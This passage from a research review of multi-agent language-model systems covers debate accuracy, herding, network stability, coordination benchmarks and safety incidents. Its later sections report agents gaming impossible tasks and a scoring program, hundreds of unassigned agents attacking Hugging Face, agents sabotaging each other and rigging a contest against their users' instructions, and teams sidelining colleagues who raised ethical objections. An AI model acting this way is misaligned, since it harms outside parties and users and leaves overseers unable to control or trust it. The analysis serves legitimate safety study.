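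| Neighbours per agent | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Llama 3.3 | Rounds until GPT-4o agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 78% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 78% | 82% | 79% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 78% | 83% | 81% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 84% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 78% | 85% | 83% | 3.4 |

A single GPT-4o agent scored 70%. Groups did better, and adding links generally raised accuracy and shortened the discussion. The trend is hardly visible for GPT-3.5. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below 0.09. If that limit applies to accuracy, the standard error could be up to nine percentage points, more than the six points GPT-4o gained from the extra links.

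Denser links also produced more high-confidence errors, especially when *α* was low. Han and colleagues show this in a chart without giving counts, so the size of the effect is unclear. The increase is compatible with well-connected groups making fewer mistakes overall, because they agree on the mistakes that remain. In rings where each agent had two neighbours, the agents could take six rounds or more to approach unanimity, while groups with at least four neighbours per agent nearly reached it by the fourth round.

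This matters if a person reviews only the claims on which the agents disagree. At the accuracies in the table, a GPT-4o group with two neighbours per agent gets about 94 claims wrong, and one with six gets about 67 wrong. Nobody has measured what share of these errors the agents still disagree on, but suppose, as an invented example, that it is half in the first group and a tenth in the second. If the reviewer corrects every error among the disputed claims, 47 errors remain in the first group and 60 in the second, even though the second was more accurate before review. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell which arrangement is safer.

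Han and colleagues also tested a star network, in which six agents report once to a central agent that decides. When every agent ran on GPT-4o, the central agent scored 82%, close to the fully connected group's 85%, with six links instead of 21. But the result depended heavily on the central agent. When the central agent and three others ran on GPT-3.5 and the other three ran on GPT-4o, it scored 77%. It agreed with the other GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time and with the GPT-4o agents 69% of the time, even though the GPT-4o agents were more accurate.

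The self-weight doesn't control everything the agents learn from each other. At *α* = 1 the program gives the neighbours no weight, but each agent still reads their reports before its next verdict. The fully connected GPT-4o agents reached agreement fastest at this setting, in 2.9 rounds, which independent agents could hardly have done. The models are also old, with GPT-3.5 dating from 2023 and the others from 2024. Han and colleagues chose them partly because their training ended before the claims appeared.

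### Teams that dilute their experts

Groups can also fail by averaging a good answer with worse ones. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a task from research on human teams. The agents had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon. Only one agent in each team received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The team discussed the task for four rounds and then settled on a joint ranking.

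The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert agent's alone. When the other agents knew who the expert was, the errors were still 82% larger, so failure to recognise the expert wasn't the main problem. In one conversation, the others wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert explained that the landing site was in sunlight and that the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

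Teams that compromised more had larger errors, and teams that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. These are correlations, but arithmetic shows why compromise would increase error. If every agent's view counts equally and all the non-experts make the same mistake, the team's error is half of that mistake with two agents, three-quarters with four and seven-eighths with eight. Pappu and colleagues found that errors increased as teams grew from two agents to four and eight.

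Naming the experts helped more when knowledge was spread across the agents. In another task, the agents ranked four candidates in a student election, and each agent had private information about one candidate. The team's error was 66% above the best individual agent's when no agent knew which agent had information about which candidate, and 17% above it when they all knew. Both figures are uncertain by about 17 percentage points.

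Compromise also offers some protection against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the team and gave it the worst possible ranking, the team's results were hardly worse. A team that deferred to anyone who claimed to be an expert might lose this protection.

Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of different models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five standard tests. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a hypothetical team that always picks a member with the right answer. The teams trailed their best single model by only 0.5 to 2 points on four tests, and by 10.5 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The experimenters used the correct answers to identify that member, so a deployed team would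 not have this information.

In these tests, discussion also beat a plain vote every time, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found no such advantage, but most of their groups were copies of one model. Discussion can give stronger members more influence than a vote, which counts all members equally. With only 100 questions per test, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The largest was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where discussion raised accuracy from 14% to 28%.

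### Bias in larger groups

Adding agents to a majority vote can make a shared bias more likely to decide the result, even if the agents never talk. Suppose each agent chooses the wrong one of two options 55% of the time. With five agents, the majority chooses it 59% of the time, and with 101 agents, 84%. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote almost always selects the answer each agent is most likely to give, so adding agents helps only if that answer is right.

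Communication between agents can create biases as well as amplify them. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that interacting language models developed shared conventions and collective biases, and that a committed minority could shift the whole group. Flint and colleagues reported in *PNAS* (2026) that collective bias changes with group size. If so, a developer can't rule out bias in a large group by testing one agent or a small group.

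Early choices can steer a large group of agents even when the agents don't exchange messages. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48, using only the titles and lyrics. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose independently. In another 16 groups of 720 agents each, the agents took turns and saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these 16 groups, the most popular songs also came first on the list.

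All 13 models followed the counts, so groups of the same model ended up with different favourites. When the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the final ranking better than the songs' popularity in the independent group did. This resembles the information cascades described earlier, except that taste in songs has no right answer. The experiment therefore shows that agents gave up their independent judgements, but not that they made errors.

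Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which people chose songs in the same way. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent popularity. The models did not consistently correct themselves in this way. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and could choose how many to try.

### Too many messages, and good messages that don't add up

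An agent is overloaded when it receives more messages than it can use, even if every message is accurate. If each agent reads one message from every other agent per round, a team of five reads 20 messages in total and a team of 50 reads 2,450. An agent may then overlook an important message, or the system may have to shorten the messages and lose details.

There is only weak evidence for a limit on how many links between agents are useful. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested five small models on mathematics and statistics questions with different numbers of links. Accuracy stopped improving at six links and fell noticeably beyond seven. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to information overload.

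The experimental set-up suggests another explanation. In the main experiments, three of the five agents were saboteurs that inserted subtle errors. Of the ten possible links, six connect an honest agent with a saboteur and only one connects the two honest agents, so adding links mostly exposes honest agents to more false messages. To test for overload, the experimenters would need a team of honest agents, or extra messages that add text without adding errors.

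The fact-checking groups show no such limit. GPT-4o's accuracy kept rising up to six neighbours per agent. Total text didn't grow much, because the better-connected groups agreed sooner. At *α* = 0.75, the GPT-4o agents used about 7,600 tokens with two neighbours each and 7,200 with six. But a test with seven agents writing short reports may be too small to reveal overload.

Several clear messages can also fail to give a useful instruction when combined. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three agents called directors guided a fourth, the builder, in making a structure from coloured blocks. Each director saw only one side of the target. The builder saw none of it, but could choose from a list of moves known to bring the structure closer to the target. In each of 20 turns, one to three directors sent messages, and the builder then placed or removed one block or asked a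 question.

Across 15 models, Nath and colleagues found that neither better individual communication nor stronger reasoning guaranteed better collaboration. This doesn't mean that better communicators made the groups worse. A clear, accurate message can add nothing if another director has just sent the same information. If three directors each describe a different missing block perfectly, the builder can act on only one of the descriptions that turn. Scoring each message separately would miss both problems. A director needs to know what the builder still lacks after hearing the others, which is harder than describing its own view accurately.

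### Whether stronger models avoid these failures

Many of these experiments used weak models, so their failures might disappear as models improve. Some results support this. Wynn's three GPT agents lost almost nothing by debating, while teams of weaker models lost a lot. In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index followed the crowd less. When popular songs came first, GPT-5 moved away from its independent choices about as much as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as much.

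But lower susceptibility did not ensure that a group corrected itself. Hashemi and colleagues found no reliable correction across the 13 models in that experiment, the newest of which included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They expect herding to decline on simple tasks but warn that it could increase again if agents face harder tasks, social pressure or rewards for agreement.

The evidence on more recent models is thin. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on auditing judgements about a company's accounts. A peer's opinion moved the judgement in eleven of twelve settings, and an outside reviewer's opinion moved it just as much. But no GPT-6 setting became more lenient in any trial when the client applied pressure.

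This weakens the claim that the latest models ignore their peers, but it doesn't show that listening to peers makes them less accurate. A careful auditor might also reconsider an estimate after a colleague objects. The experiments by Wynn, Choi, Han and Pappu measured accuracy, but only in models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from them whether a debate between current models would be more accurate than a vote on their first answers.

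As models improve, only some of these failures are likely to fade. A model that can check a proof can rely less on how many other agents accept it, so its beliefs would tend to move toward the correct answer during discussion instead of following a martingale. Greater ability gives less protection against information cascades, which can form even among perfectly rational agents. It also doesn't make copies of the same model independent. If training gave them all the same false belief, each copy may find the others' arguments sound and become more confident in the mistake.

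## Unstable interaction and projects no one assigned

When agents respond to each other, a small change by one can lead to larger changes that it then has to respond to. Suppose one agent rewrites a file. Two others adjust their code to fit, and the first agent then has to adjust to both of them. The group settles if each round of changes is smaller than the last, but if each round is larger, the agents keep working without making progress, even though every adjustment was sensible.

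### When more links make a group unstable

Ecologists used to think that ecosystems with many species and many links between them were especially stable. May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, showed that the opposite is true if the links are random. Suppose a system has *n* parts, and *x*<sub>i</sub> measures how far part *i* is from its resting level. After a small disturbance, the parts change according to

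d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>.

The first term pulls each part back to rest. The second adds up the pushes it gets from the others. Each possible link exists with probability *C*, the density, and the strengths of the links vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of σ. In a large system of this kind, small disturbances almost certainly die out if

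σ√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly grow if the left-hand side is above 1.

About *nC* other parts act on each part. Their pushes are equally likely to be up or down, so they partly cancel and their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable if this combined push is weaker than the part's own pull back to rest, which has a strength of 1.

For example, a group of 25 agents with σ at 0.3 is stable at a density of 0.2, where each agent responds to about five others and σ√(*nC*) is 0.67. If the density rises to 0.6, each agent responds to about 15 others, σ√(*nC*) reaches 1.16, and the group becomes unstable. The limit for stability is about 11 others per agent, and halving the strength of the links would raise it to about 44.

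For AI agents, *x* could stand for how much more work than usual an agent has, and *a* for how strongly that excess adds to another agent's work. But groups of agents might not meet May's assumptions that links are random, independent and push up as often as down, that every part returns to rest equally fast, and that disturbances are small.

The direction of the effects between members of a system can matter more than the number of links. In a predator–prey pair, more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey. Allesina and Tang, in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011), found that systems made of such pairs can grow much larger and remain stable. With σ at 0.5 and a density of 0.1, the stability limit is 40 species for a random system and 304 for a predator–prey system. A writer and a reviewer may have a similar relationship, because more text draws more objections,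 which lead the writer to cut text.

If two agents each create more work for the other, the pushes add up instead of cancelling. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives the condition for systems in which every link works like this:

σ(*n* − 1)*C*√(2/π) < 1.

With 25 agents, σ at 0.3 and a density of 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.15, so the sparse group that was stable with random links is now unstable. With writer–reviewer links, the limit on σ√(*nC*) rises from 1 to 2.75, and even the dense group, at 1.16, is stable. A designer who wants a stable group should therefore ask how the agents respond to each other's messages before counting the links.

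Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, suggests testing particular systems instead of averaging over random ones. These tests can account for some parts recovering more slowly than others. One test guarantees that a system is stable if the imbalance between the two directions of its links is too small to overwhelm the part with the weakest pull back to rest. In a group of agents, the one slowest to correct itself could therefore limit how much imbalance the whole group can tolerate.

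May's formula also assumes that existing links keep their strength when the system gains new ones. An agent with limited attention may instead divide it among all the agents it hears from. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) models groups of this kind, and the best-connected group in its model is the most stable. Five fully connected agents can influence each other four times as strongly as five agents in a star before the group becomes unstable. The star becomes unstable first because its centre and its outer agents can swing in opposite directions. This result comes from a mathematical model, though simulations matched it.

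Errors can also build up when no single disturbance grows. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) used a measure related to May's to predict which networks of language models would be stable. The measure ranked a chain as the most stable because each agent passes its work to the next and gets nothing back. But the chain had the largest total error, about twice that of a star or a mesh, because each agent added random mistakes that accumulated along the chain.

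Stability in May's sense isn't always desirable either. A group that has settled on a wrong answer may be stable, and one agent with better evidence can change that answer only if a small disturbance can grow.

### Conversations that do not settle

Two agents joined by a single link can get stuck in a loop. For example, a support agent might pass a refund request to a billing agent, which returns it because some details are missing, and the support agent then sends it again unchanged. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "infinite agentic loop" for cases where model calls, tools or handoffs between agents repeat because nothing effectively limits them. They built a program that searches for such loops and tested it on 6,549 repositories of agent code. Limiting the number of handoffs would stop a loop between two agents, but lowering the density of links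 would not.

Two agents can also talk for thousands of turns without getting stuck in a technical sense. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a designer agent that suggested improvements with a programmer agent that wrote code. They asked 12 pairs of open models to write a "mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C and let each pair continue for up to 10,000 turns.

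Only one pair, two copies of the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, started with a correct program and kept it until the end. Three other pairs started with a correct program but lost it after 3, 21 and 69 turns and never recovered it. The remaining eight never produced one. Stopping every pair after the first turn would therefore have left four correct programs instead of one.

Most pairs eventually repeated themselves, some for more than 9,000 turns. One pair ended by exchanging farewells. Correct programs came from the programmer. When a pair lost one, the designer had usually started the drift by bringing up a related topic. Two pairs never solved the task, even though every program they wrote compiled.

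These results come from one vague task, two runs per pair and fairly small models. The study also doesn't show that the partner caused the drift. A lone programmer told to keep improving its code for 10,000 turns might have lost the right answer too, so a fair comparison would need to include one.

Newer models do better at settling on a shared result, but some do so by avoiding each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and each could propose changes to the common version. The 80 agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and the 80 on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876, but few made it into the game. For both models, the share of changes that were included fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

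Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but each worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference. Every group had a forum, so the results show that a channel alone does not make agents coordinate well, but not how the same agents would have managed without one.

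### Conflicts that escalate

Agents can also conflict when different people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic had three copies of one model work on the same Python server program. It told each copy to convert the program to a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran this experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

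In runs with every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised some of their own code as another agent's. Each agent's defence looked like an attack to the other two, so the conflict escalated through the kind of mutually reinforcing links that make a group unstable. This could happen without conversation because each agent could see what was happening to its work.

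Messages often ended the conflict. In many of the runs that ended well, agents left notes explaining their instructions, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended when one agent forced the others out or never ended. But more capable models weren't always gentler. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating.

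A truce can still leave users worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled a disagreement between their users, without asking any of them, by holding a contest to find which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

Activity can get out of control even when agents don't message each other. Anthropic also asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they checked for openings up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

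Simulated towns allow a wider range of interactions than a dispute over one server. The company Emergence AI has simulated some towns with AI agents. It made only a few runs and reported the results itself, so they may suggest what to look for but can't establish how often a group of agents goes wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had assigned them this task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

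On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. In the process they noticed signs of other agents, and one set up a message board.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On the first evening, the agents mostly asked each other questions and worked on valid solutions. By 10 July, most messages were about making the scoring program accept a result an agent had obtained by cheating.

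The attack developed from this work. The agents hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring program worked. On 11 July, one agent posted a way to begin, another confirmed it, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join. About 700 agents eventually took part.

Much of this effort rested on a mistake. After reading a paper about the test, the agents believed that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The board let the agents pool what they knew, but it also let hundreds of them work for days on this nonexistent problem.

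### What the message board added

When an isolated agent's run ends, it loses everything it has found out. On the board, one agent's discovery became available to all the others, and agents that arrived later could build on it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

The board also let agents divide the work. One agent acted as coordinator, reasoning that "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients then passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for using shared equipment, including ways to claim it and to veto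 someone else's plan, but these rules sometimes failed.

As the attack accelerated, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the group's research would be widely useful and because they were inclined to help their peers.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This helps the group only if agents can share what they learn. Suppose an experiment ruins the task of the agent that runs it, but has a 1% chance of producing a discovery that would rescue 500 other tasks. If the agent can report the result, the group loses one task and saves five on average. The coordinator had long-running agents recruit others to take these risks. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and therefore little to lose, and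 sometimes put considerable pressure on them to volunteer.

AE Studio, a company that researches AI safety, ran controlled trials to test how pressure from other agents affects an agent's behavior. Agents leaked a secret in 15% of runs on a forum where their peers pressured them, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. Agents could communicate on both forums, so the difference came from how their peers behaved.

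Peer influence may not be the only reason so many agents joined the attack. Copies of one model often make the same choice independently, as they did at the fork table. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name. Many of the agents on OpenAI's board shared a model and a goal, so some would probably have reacted the same way to the same information even without encouragement, though they still needed the board to get that information.

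We also cannot measure the board's effect by comparing its users with the other agents in the test, because the agents that found it were usually those that already had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They might have behaved worse than the rest even in isolation, though they probably would not have acted as one group with a common target.

A controlled comparison by Anthropic suggests a more modest gain in ability from giving agents a forum. Forty-five agents with a forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a separate agent judged their findings. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But about half of the group's finds were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two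 methods were about equally efficient. The freedom to choose where to search may therefore explain much of the group's advantage. The two sets of flaws were also largely different, with only 12 in common.

A public board also gives every agent a chance to warn the others, but in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. By that morning, many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring program. We can't tell which contributed more to the drop, so we don't know whether removing the coordinators earlier would have stopped the attack.

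The inquiry had important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had the main board's messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts, but a small share of the relevant activity was missing. There was too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The total number of messages is therefore more reliable than the estimates of what the messages were about.

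METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of AI models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose some wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from allowing such investigations, but they stand by their main claims.

### When a team drops an objection

Agents can behave worse in a team even when they use an approved channel for their assigned task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal in a situation based on a real case brought by an American regulator. In the other two, agents wrote software to choose which news articles to recommend or which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

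In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers included low-income households and minority communities who often extended or refinanced their debts. A single agent running on Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused to target these customers and proposed ways to improve their finances. A team of agents proposed finding such customers by postcode, offering loans designed for repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

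A language model graded each proposal for business value and for what the researchers call ethics, which is how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent on the loan task scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Opus 4.1 teams also had higher average business scores and lower average ethics scores than single agents on each type of task.

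Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received full marks for ethics. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams in the consultancy tasks, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

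One way communication contributed to this result was by letting agents bypass colleagues who objected. Agents in the consultancy worked by email and could choose which of their contacts to write to. When some refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, others ignored them and stopped including them in emails. Suppose each of eight agents independently has a 60% chance of refusing, and the work goes ahead if at least one is willing. Refusals would then stop the work less than 2% of the time, compared with 60% if there were only one agent. Copies of one model aren't independent, so the real difference would be smaller, but being able to write only to willing colleagues still makes it harder for a refusal to stop the work.

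Division of labour could have produced much of the gap without this. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting costs, usually did not. An agent working alone had to consider the whole request. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules against misinformation, while most teams relied on the predictions alone.

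The software teams also communicated much less than the consultancy. Their members received assignments as tickets and otherwise interacted only to ask each other for approval of their work. They still scored lower on ethics than single agents, by 0.14 on the news task and 0.15 on the sepsis task, compared with 0.48 in the consultancy. The consultancy's gap might be larger because its agents communicated more, but the different tasks and scoring methods could explain it just as well.

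Too little effective communication may even have caused some of the harm. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method itself and could have objected, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy's structure, size, roles and connections across 90 teams. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most, while the pattern of connections made little difference. This small effect of connections counts against denser communication as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out communication altogether, because agents in all 90 teams could write to at least some of the others.

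In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, while single agents scored about 0.95. A team of two has one possible link between agents, and a team of eight has 28. If the number of links were the main cause, ethics scores should have fallen much further in the larger teams. The drop between one agent and two fits better with the idea that dividing the task causes most of the harm, although communication also starts at that point. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving specialists the same parts of a task and having them all report to one writer, then changing only whether the specialists can message each other.

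A better model can remove most of the ethics gap between teams and single agents, even if the team still divides its work and communicates. With Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, both single agents and teams became more ethical, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

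## What goes wrong when agents communicate too little

Suppose four agents share a computing cluster overnight and can't talk to each other. Two each spend an hour preparing the same dataset. A third finds that the dataset is corrupt and stops using it, while the others train on it until morning. All four take more processors than they need, because each finishes sooner that way whatever the others do. Together they slow the cluster so much that they all finish late.

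A channel would help with each of these problems for a different reason. Agents duplicate or undo each other's work when they don't know what the others are doing, and a short message or a fixed rule can prevent that. When only one agent holds a piece of evidence, the others can't use it until it reaches them. The four agents would keep competing for processors even if they all knew everything, because each would still gain by taking more. A channel helps there only if the agents make promises and have some reason to keep them.

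### Sharing a budget or a queue

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared three ways to serve several users who share a resource. A coordinator is one agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents have no tool for messaging each other. A talking team is the same but has a messaging tool. Comparing the two teams shows the effect of messaging, while the coordinator also has the advantage of holding all the information in one place. The experiment covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from 2026: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba.

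In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens. The budget was always too small to finish every job. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents could start, stop and resize any researcher's jobs, and had to infer each job's importance from what its owner said about deadlines and consequences. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible plan.

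| Model | Coordinator | Talking team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Teams did very badly here without communication, but talking recovered less than half of what a coordinator achieved. One reason is that many agents in large teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with later starts and, most strongly, with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

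The talking teams seem to have lacked an agent to decide which jobs to drop. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the total value of the work, teams of both Claude models did better at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator.

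A second setting suggests that a lead is useful only if it knows what to prioritise. Four users each wanted a software fix included in a release, but their agents shared one or two test machines and couldn't test every fix before the deadline. Teams whose agents talked to each other achieved 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. In the hardest scenario, with one test machine, adding a lead that had no guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%.

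In that scenario, Opus 5 agents with no lead scored 97% when they knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents scored only 67% with the order alone, and 95% when they also had a rule that the last fix on the list must drop out. The same rule lowered the Opus 5 score to 83%. Each variant had only four or five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large gains came from settling the priorities in advance, without changing the channel.

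### Code that merges but doesn't work

Programmers face a similar problem when they change the same software at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one new feature each to add to the same codebase. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. A program then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but their reference solutions made conflicting changes to the code in 77% of the 652 tasks.

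Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, where the two versions change the same lines incompatibly, for four of the five models tested. The reduction was about 30%, according to the CooperBench documentation. But messages made no significant difference to the share of tasks completed for any of the models, although agents used up to a fifth of their steps on them.

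Agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing who edits which lines. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of tasks, compared with 52% for pairs that didn't. But code that merges cleanly can still fail its tests. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the combined program didn't work.

Khatua and colleagues also looked for the main cause of 50 failed attempts. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its partner couldn't check. Only 26% came from breakdowns in communication itself, such as a question that got no answer. So in most of these cases, the agents needed to make better use of the messages they had, and more capacity to communicate would probably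 not have helped.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent adds its own feature, some decline is inevitable because more features have to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual drop was steeper, which fits the idea that coordination gets harder as the group grows.

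### A clinic where silent agents did better

The third setting in *Worse Together* tests what happens when evidence arrives in pieces. Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is already full, and each call goes to a different agent, with 17 to 52 agents in total. To fit an urgent patient in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then find the displaced patient a new one. An urgent case counts as a success only if both patients are booked, the urgent one by the deadline.

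In half of the 24 scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call, and in the other half the facts are spread across two to five calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks one agent to move next week's blood test. His daughter then calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The clinic's rules say that anyone on warfarin who starts a drug that interacts with it needs a test the same day, but neither call alone shows that he needs one.

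| Model | Coordinator, facts together | Talking team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Talking team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

For three of the models, the talking team nearly matched the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts at once, but fell well behind when the facts were scattered. Most teams did no worse when Paliskara and colleagues removed the messaging tool, so this gap is weaker evidence for more communication than it seems. Across both kinds of scenario, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without the tool and 69.5% with it, and Qwen3.8-max teams in 80.9% and 76.5%. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol teams also did at least as well without it.

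Only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages, at 66.6% compared with 63.4% without them, and a technical problem may explain part of the difference. In the silent teams, its agents often sent several empty replies in a row, and the experiment's software then shut them down. In the scattered scenarios, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients then called back and got no answer, and none of them got a booking by the deadline.

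The silent agents could still share evidence through the patient notes, which every agent could read. Whoever handles a patient next will find the notes, while a message may go to a colleague who never deals with that patient. Paliskara and colleagues point to the notes as a difference from the token-budget setting, where silent teams collapsed. Confirming that explanation would require running the silent clinic without the notes.

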